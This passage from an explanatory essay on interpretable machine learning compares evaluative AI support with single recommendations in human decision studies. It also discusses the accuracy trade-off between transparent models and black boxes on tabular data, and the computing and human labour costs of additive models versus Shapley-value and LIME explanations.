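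A third of the participants worked without AI. Another third saw one highlighted suggestion with a short justification, and the rest could read arguments for and against several laws. For each person with AI support, the AI was right about one illegal post and wrong about the other.

| | One suggestion with a justification | Arguments for and against several laws |
|---|---|---|
| Correct choices when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
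| Correct choices when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

The difference in the first row is large. Evaluative AI helped most when the AI's error was plausible, such as confusing incitement to crime with incitement to hatred. It helped less when the suggested law had nothing to do with the post, because more people noticed such errors anyway. The 4.7-point difference in the second row was not statistically significant, but the study also could not establish that the two methods were equally good.

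However, the evaluative version did not present balanced evidence. When the AI was wrong, the researchers wrote stronger arguments for the wrong law, and many of the other laws had only weak or placeholder arguments. People may have done better mainly because no answer was highlighted. The accuracy comparison also left out the people who worked without AI, so it does not show whether the arguments were better than no help.

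Although choices improved, two trained raters found no reliable difference among the three groups in the completeness, proportionality, depth or overall quality of their written reasons.

### What clinicians asked for

Experts at work may want something different. Over 18 months, Sporsem and colleagues followed a Norwegian team developing an AI system to predict the risk of cerebral palsy from three-minute videos of infants. The developers expected clinicians to want technical explanations from methods such as SHAP. When asked, the clinicians couldn't say what they needed, so the team showed them plain risk scores and waited for questions.

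The clinicians were slightly worried about the second infant, but the system put the risk at 1%. One of them asked to see what the prediction was based on, so that she could check whether she and the model were "thinking alike". The team later noticed that the clinicians settled a disagreement by replaying a short video clip until they all saw the same sign. The team then built a graph of the predicted risk for every five seconds of video.

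For the third infant, the clinicians followed the graph to a clenched fist near the end of the recording. A clenched fist can be a sign of cerebral palsy, but they judged it harmless without other signs. For the eighth infant, the system predicted a risk of 76%, although the clinicians thought the risk was low. They rewatched the video, did an additional assessment and kept their conclusion, but decided to monitor the child more closely.

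The clinicians used the graph to test their own judgment, much as Miller would want. The graph displayed a risk score rather than evidence for and against a diagnosis, so it was not fully evaluative AI. The study involved three clinicians and nine infants and did not measure whether the clinicians' decisions improved. To protect the infants' care, the team showed each prediction only after the clinicians had decided on further treatment.

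### Why the results differ

One reason the results differ is how often the AI was wrong. In the two experiments with clear benefits, on house prices and illegal posts, the researchers arranged for it to be wrong half the time. It was wrong for 25% of the people in the income study and 30% of the word puzzles. Evaluative AI did not improve accuracy in either of those studies.

For illegal posts, evaluative AI increased correct choices by 28 percentage points when the AI was wrong and reduced them by 4.7 when it was right, so the two methods would do equally well if the AI were wrong in about 14% of cases. With an error rate of 5%, the single suggestion would lead to 85% correct choices and the evaluative version to 82%. For house prices, the two methods would be equal at an error rate of about 24%, even if everyone who departed from a wrong prediction found the right answer. These estimates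 assume that people would behave the same way with a more reliable AI and that all errors are equally serious, whereas a hospital might accept a few more ordinary errors to avoid a rare disaster caused by following the AI.

The benefit of explanations also depends on how much people have left to learn. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two earlier experiments in which AI helped people detect deceptive texts and judge whether texts were positive or negative. The tasks differed substantially in how much an explanation could add to what people already knew, which helps explain the mixed results. The paper recommends first testing people without explanations, then choosing explanations that supply what they lack. In the income study, people without AI had a Brier score of 0.200 and the model had 0.178, so even understanding the model perfectly could have improved their predictions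 only slightly.

People also have to look at the evidence, which takes time. In the income study, participants had to click buttons to see it, and more than a third of the evaluative group skipped it at least once. In the word puzzles, people with evidence but no recommendation took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for people with a plain recommendation. Twenty extra seconds hardly matter for a diagnosis, but they would add hours of work for a moderator with thousands of posts to review.

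All four experiments on evaluative AI recruited members of the public online, and the results could be better or worse with experts. Le and colleagues mention studies in which radiologists who made their own assessment first were less inclined to use AI advice, even though the AI was more accurate. For such users, the main danger is ignoring good advice, and withholding the recommendation might make that worse. But experts may be better at spotting bad evidence. In the survey by Kaur and colleagues, the more experienced data scientists were less willing to use a model whose charts made no sense.

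### Missing comparisons

None of these experiments shows whether people understand built-in reasons better than post-hoc attributions when both are displayed the same way. The house-price study used built-in weights and found a benefit, while the income study used SHAP and found none, but the studies also differed in task, layout and error rate. Whether the reasons were built in or post-hoc may not have mattered, since SHAP can reproduce a logistic regression's own centred terms.

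A fair test would need models for which the two kinds of reasons differ. Researchers could train an additive model and an equally accurate black box on the same data, then show the additive model's terms and the black box's SHAP values in the same chart format. Participants would predict how each model responds to a changed input and decide cases, including some the model gets wrong. The model of the two clashing drugs would be a good test case.

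The experiments on evaluative AI were also short, with each person making four to twenty decisions. Over months of use, people might learn which kinds of evidence to distrust, or they might stop reading the evidence and choose whichever option has the longest positive bars.

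## Cost: accuracy, computation and labour

A transparent classifier that gives faithful, clear reasons may still be a poor choice if it makes many more mistakes than a black box or takes too much work to build. Post-hoc attribution lets the developer keep the most accurate model, but the explanations take computing time and need checking.

### Must an accurate model be complex?

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman argued that simple, readable models usually predict less accurately than complex ones, a conflict he called the Occam dilemma. He gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability but a B for prediction. *The Price of Interpretability* (2019) describes many practitioners as reluctant to give up the accuracy of black boxes.

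Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, answers Breiman with another of his own ideas. The Rashomon effect is the existence of many different models that fit the same data about equally well. For a chosen family of models, the Rashomon set contains every model f that satisfies

loss(f) ≤ lowest loss + ε

where the loss measures average error and ε is a small tolerance. If the lowest loss is 0.40 and ε is 0.01, every model with a loss of up to 0.41 belongs to the set.

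Rudin's argument starts from noise, meaning that people with identical records can have different outcomes. Noise makes it hard to tell good models apart. In a test on 1,000 cases, chance typically shifts an accuracy of 80% by about 1.3 percentage points, but one of 99% by only 0.3. Noise also leads complex models to learn accidental patterns, so modellers do better with simpler families, in which a larger share of the models perform about equally well. When this set of similarly accurate models, called the Rashomon set, is large, it can contain many models similar to any complicated one in it. Some of these may be simple enough to read, much as a curve with many bends has smoother curves near it.

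Under this argument, an accurate simple model is likely but not guaranteed, because the argument holds only if simple models can approximate the complicated ones. For example, an additive model cannot come close to predicting whether a staircase light controlled by two switches is on unless it includes a term for the pair.

Rudin suggests that Breiman saw a conflict between accuracy and interpretability because he compared complex models with plain linear models and with trees grown by his own program, CART. CART picks one test at a time and does not optimise the tree as a whole. Modern programs can often find small, accurate trees within minutes.

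A large Rashomon set also has the drawback that the reasons for a prediction can depend on which model is chosen. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) points out that models that perform almost equally well can rely on different features and make different predictions. Two equally accurate scorecards could refuse the same applicant for different reasons, even though each reason accurately reflects how its scorecard works.

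### Accuracy on tables of features

*Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) compared many classifiers on four collections of data sets, using at most 1,600 training cases from each set. XGBoost and CatBoost train boosted trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. TabICLv2 is a tabular foundation model, a neural network already trained on many other tables. It reads the labelled cases of a new data set and classifies further cases without more training.

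The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The last row weights each collection by its number of data sets.

| Collection | Data sets | Logistic regression | EBM | XGBoost | CatBoost | TabICLv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-18 | 69 | 76.4 | 84.0 | 84.2 | 84.9 | 87.2 |
| TabArena-Lite | 38 | 80.6 | 86.5 | 86.3 | 86.6 | 88.0 |
| TALENT | 181 | 73.8 | 77.9 | 79.4 | 79.9 | 83.0 |
| BeyondArena | 98 | 78.0 | 82.5 | 81.6 | 82.4 | 83.9 |
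| All | 386 | 76.0 | 81.0 | 81.5 | 82.1 | 84.5 |

Replacing straight lines with the EBM's curves raises accuracy by five points, which supports Rudin's view that Breiman's idea of a simple model was too narrow. The EBM still makes about 11 more errors per 1,000 cases than CatBoost, and 35 more than TabICLv2. *TabTune* (2025) reports that foundation models have a similar lead over boosted trees, typically two to four points.

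These results are evidence against Rudin's stronger claim that complex neural networks have made no progress on many noisy problems because they cannot. They do not refute it, because the collections include both noisy and cleaner tables.

Leaderboards can make the accuracy gap look larger. *TabArena* (2025) ranks models by Elo, a rating based on how often a model wins, not by how much. A 400-point lead means expected odds of 10 to 1 (*TabPFN-3*, 2026). Tuned CatBoost scored 1,475 and the tuned EBM 1,236, so CatBoost should win on about 80% of data sets. Yet on the TabArena-Lite collection in the table above, CatBoost's average accuracy was only 0.1 percentage points higher. The two comparisons use different measures and amounts of training data, which may partly explain the discrepancy, but a model can also win often by small margins.

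TabArena's second measure reflects the size of the gap. On average, the best method's error on a data set was 15.0% lower than the EBM's and 7.8% lower than CatBoost's. For example, if the EBM's error were 0.20, an error 15% lower would be 0.17.

Foundation models have since moved further ahead. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents one that scored 1,676 on the same benchmark but placed only 11th of 99 methods.

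Gaps on single data sets are less reliable. On the six data sets that Zhao and Welsch used to test their flags, XGBoost's AUC exceeded that of an EBM without pairwise terms by 0.001 (breast cancer) to 0.023 (German credit applications). The credit data are among the hardest of the six to predict, so a transparent model can still be less accurate when the data are noisy. XGBoost led by 0.013 on heart disease, but Liyanage and Thayasivam cite figures from the EBM software's documentation in which the EBM led by 0.047 on a heart disease data set. Differences in data splits and settings can therefore matter more than the type of model.

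The choice of transparent model also matters. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared seven transparent classifiers on 79 data sets. The EBM had a slight advantage, naive Bayes did badly on most of the data sets, and the other five were hard to rank. Measurable properties of a data set, such as its size or class balance, did not reliably predict which classifier would do best, so a developer has to try several. The study included no black boxes, so it can't show how transparent models compare with them.

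Eisenberg and colleagues also tested their own compromise, which regains accuracy by making part of the computation opaque again. Their classifier fits one linear formula to TabICLv2's predictions for the whole data set. For each new case, it then uses TabICLv2 to find similar training cases and fits a linear correction to them. The combined formula produces the scores, so its terms are exact reasons for them. The classifier's accuracy was 1.1 percentage points lower than TabICLv2's, and it beat CatBoost in 266 of the 386 comparisons. But the explanation omits how TabICLv2 chose the similar cases, and a feature with a weight of zero may have influenced that choice.

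### Accuracy on images and text

Rudin expects the Rashomon argument to be weaker for images and language, where labels are much less noisy. For example, a photograph that contains a chair will always contain one. Complex neural networks dominate these fields.

The classifiers described earlier fit this pattern. The prototype networks that recognise birds contain a deep network, and the Tsetlin machine scored lower than BERT, an old model, on most of the text tasks.

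Each column in a table usually represents something people understand, such as age or income. An image classifier has to construct meaningful features from pixels, and nobody has found an interpretable way to do this that is as accurate as a deep network on difficult images.

*Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) introduced the first method for approximating a Rashomon set for image classifiers. The method finds many ProtoPNets with nearly equal accuracy. All of them contain a deep network, so finding many of them does not show that a fully readable alternative exists.

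### The computing cost of transparent models

The reasons for an additive model's prediction take no extra computation, because they are the terms the model adds up to make the prediction. In the TabArena tests, a tuned EBM classified 1,000 cases in 0.02 seconds. Training took 4.7 seconds per 1,000 cases with default settings and about 22 minutes with tuning, slightly less than CatBoost either way.

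EBMs take longer to train on larger data sets. With default settings, Liyanage and Thayasivam trained one in 22 seconds on heart disease data, four minutes on income data and nearly eight minutes on card fraud data. After they searched for better settings, the income model trained in 26 seconds with the same AUC, but the search itself required training many models.

Finding the smallest good model can take much more computation than finding a good one. Billa and colleagues tested a program that searches for provably optimal small trees. Its trees had far fewer nodes than ordinary ones and were about as accurate, but training took roughly 100 times as long. Finding every good tree, known as the full Rashomon set, is harder still. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) describes the memory and time needed as immense, even for small trees. The program it presents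 recovers almost all of the set with a small fraction of that memory and time.

### The computing cost of Shapley values

With n features, an exact Shapley calculation may need the model's average output for 2ⁿ sets of known features. That is 1,048,576 sets for 20 features and more than a billion for 30. If each average uses 100 background cases, explaining one prediction from 20 features could take over 100 million runs of the model.

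Sampling avoids this but introduces error. The number of samples needed for each feature is

samples = z² × σ² / e²

where e is the tolerated error, σ² is the variance of the sampled differences and z is 2.58 for 99% confidence. Štrumbelj and Kononenko calculate that an error of at most 0.01 takes about 65,000 samples per feature in the worst case. Halving the error takes four times as many. A tolerance of 0.01 also leaves the sign of a score of 0.005 uncertain.

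In practice, the variance is usually much lower. For the most complex model trained on a breast cancer data set with nine features, the formula gives about 60,000 samples in total, each requiring two runs of the model. On a laptop of the time, most explanations took less than a minute, but an explanation for one model with 279 features took over an hour. The amount of computation also depends on what the model has learned. If it gives every case the same answer, the variance is zero and a few samples are enough.

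For tree models, a program can compute exact Shapley values using a shortcut that *Explainable AI for Trees* helped to popularise. The additivity axiom allows the program to explain each leaf of each tree separately and add up the results. Each leaf's calculation needs only the features on the path to that leaf, because no others affect whether a case reaches it.

Suppose we compare a patient with one background case. Let a be the number of features on the path whose tests only the patient passes, and b the number whose tests only the background case passes. Both cases pass the remaining tests. A mixture of the two cases reaches the leaf only if it takes the a features from the patient and the b features from the background case. Counting the orders in which this happens gives

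share of each of the a features = leaf value × (a − 1)! × b! / (a + b)!

share of each of the b features = −leaf value × a! × (b − 1)! / (a + b)!

For example, a leaf worth 0.6 might require a fever, an age over 65 and no diabetes. The patient is 70 with a fever and diabetes, and the background case is 50 with neither. Here a is 2 and b is 1, so fever and age each get +0.1 and diabetes gets −0.2. The program repeats this for every leaf and background case and averages over the background cases. The computation grows with the number of leaves instead of doubling with each feature.

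No fast method can compute exact Shapley values for every model unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Shapley values add up to the difference between the prediction and the model's average output, so a fast method for computing them would also give the average quickly. A neural network can be built to output 1 for a correct solution to a logic puzzle and 0 for any other input. Its average output over all possible inputs is above zero only if the puzzle has a solution, and for some puzzles, determining whether one exists is as hard as any problem in NP. Sampling does not solve this problem, because an estimate with an error of 0.01 cannot distinguish one solution among a billion inputs from none.

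### Paying once or for every prediction

LIME and Kernel SHAP run the classifier on a new set of altered inputs for every explanation. Eisenberg and colleagues timed both on their own classifier. LIME took 14.6 seconds per case and Kernel SHAP 53.7, whereas the classifier produced its prediction and built-in reasons together in 0.027 seconds. The gap would be smaller for a simpler classifier, because this one runs a foundation model and computes a new local fit for each altered input.

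A developer can reduce the computing time per case by training a second model to produce the attributions. In the same tests, these models took 41 to 105 seconds to prepare for each data set and then added almost no time per prediction, so their total time fell below LIME's after three to eight predictions.

The black-box version of weight of evidence also does most of its computation in advance. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues fit one model of how probable the features are in each class and reuse it for every explanation, whereas LIME fits a new linear model for each prediction. If LIME uses 5,000 altered copies per case, explaining 10,000 loan decisions takes 50 million runs of the classifier. But a fault in the shared model can affect every explanation.

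### Human labour

Researchers measure computing time more often than human labour, so the labour of explanation is harder to compare. It begins with making features that people can understand, which post-hoc attribution needs as much as an interpretable classifier does. From 2007, Rudin's team predicted manhole fires and explosions in New York from dispatchers' typed notes and electrical records dating back to the 1880s. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression. Because engineers could understand the logistic regression, their comments helped the team find faults in the data. Rudin credits this work with making the predictions more accurate.

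Reviewing a transparent model takes time in proportion to its size. At five minutes per term, the 56 terms of the pneumonia model would take less than five hours, but the 4,456 terms of the readmission model would take more than nine working weeks. The reviewer also has to know the subject, like the doctors who recognised that the asthma term was misleading. Retraining can change the terms, so the reviewer has to repeat some of the review.

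Instead of editing terms by hand, users can choose from a Rashomon set, a group of many good models. Heile and colleagues note that this choice lets users apply knowledge that is hard to express in a formula. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* applies this approach to image classifiers, aiming to let users edit them in real time.

Large language models have too many concepts to label by hand. Steerling's designers automated the labelling of more than 33,000 concepts, but checking the labels would still take more than 550 hours at one minute per concept.

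Users also need training. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues wrote a 40-minute tutorial for their charts, and they argue that every interpretability tool should come with a tutorial. Teaching 300 doctors for 40 minutes each would take 200 hours of the doctors' time in total. The data scientists who misread SHAP charts in the study by Kaur and colleagues needed a tutorial too.

Post-hoc attribution does not require anyone to review the model's terms, but it requires other work. Someone has to choose the background cases and the scale, repeat methods that involve chance, and test important claims by running the model on edited inputs. An attribution method that passes these tests for one patient may still be wrong for the next, because features may interact differently. In an additive model, by contrast, correcting the asthma term once corrects it for every patient with asthma.

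### Who pays, and when

The approaches divide the costs differently between the developer, before deployment, and the user, at each prediction.

| Approach | Before deployment | At each prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Point score or additive model | Training, and expert review of the terms | Adding up the terms |
| Boosted trees with exact Shapley values | Training, and choice of background cases and scale | A calculation for every leaf, and checks of important claims |
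| Black box with LIME or Kernel SHAP | Training, and choice of settings | Many runs of the model, and checks of important claims |
| Black box with an explainer fitted in advance | Training and testing two models | Little computing, but checks of important claims |

Whether an additive model or post-hoc attribution takes less labour depends on how many predictions need an explanation. If experts would need 60 hours to review the additive model and six minutes to check each attribution properly, the two would take the same time at 600 explanations. A lender that has to explain 50 refusals a day would reach that number in 12 working days. A laboratory that wants to understand 20 unusual predictions would need only two hours to check the attributions.

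Lost accuracy can outweigh these savings. Much of the harm from extra errors falls on patients and customers, and it continues for as long as the model is in use. At the average accuracy gaps in the tests by Eisenberg and colleagues, a lender making 10,000 decisions with an EBM would make about 110 more mistakes than with CatBoost and 350 more than with TabICLv2. On data where the gap is close to zero, as it was between the EBM and CatBoost on two of the four collections, the lender would lose little accuracy by choosing the transparent model.

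A lender can also save money by not checking its attributions at all, but any errors may then harm applicants. For example, an applicant might spend months paying off a debt that had little effect on the refusal.
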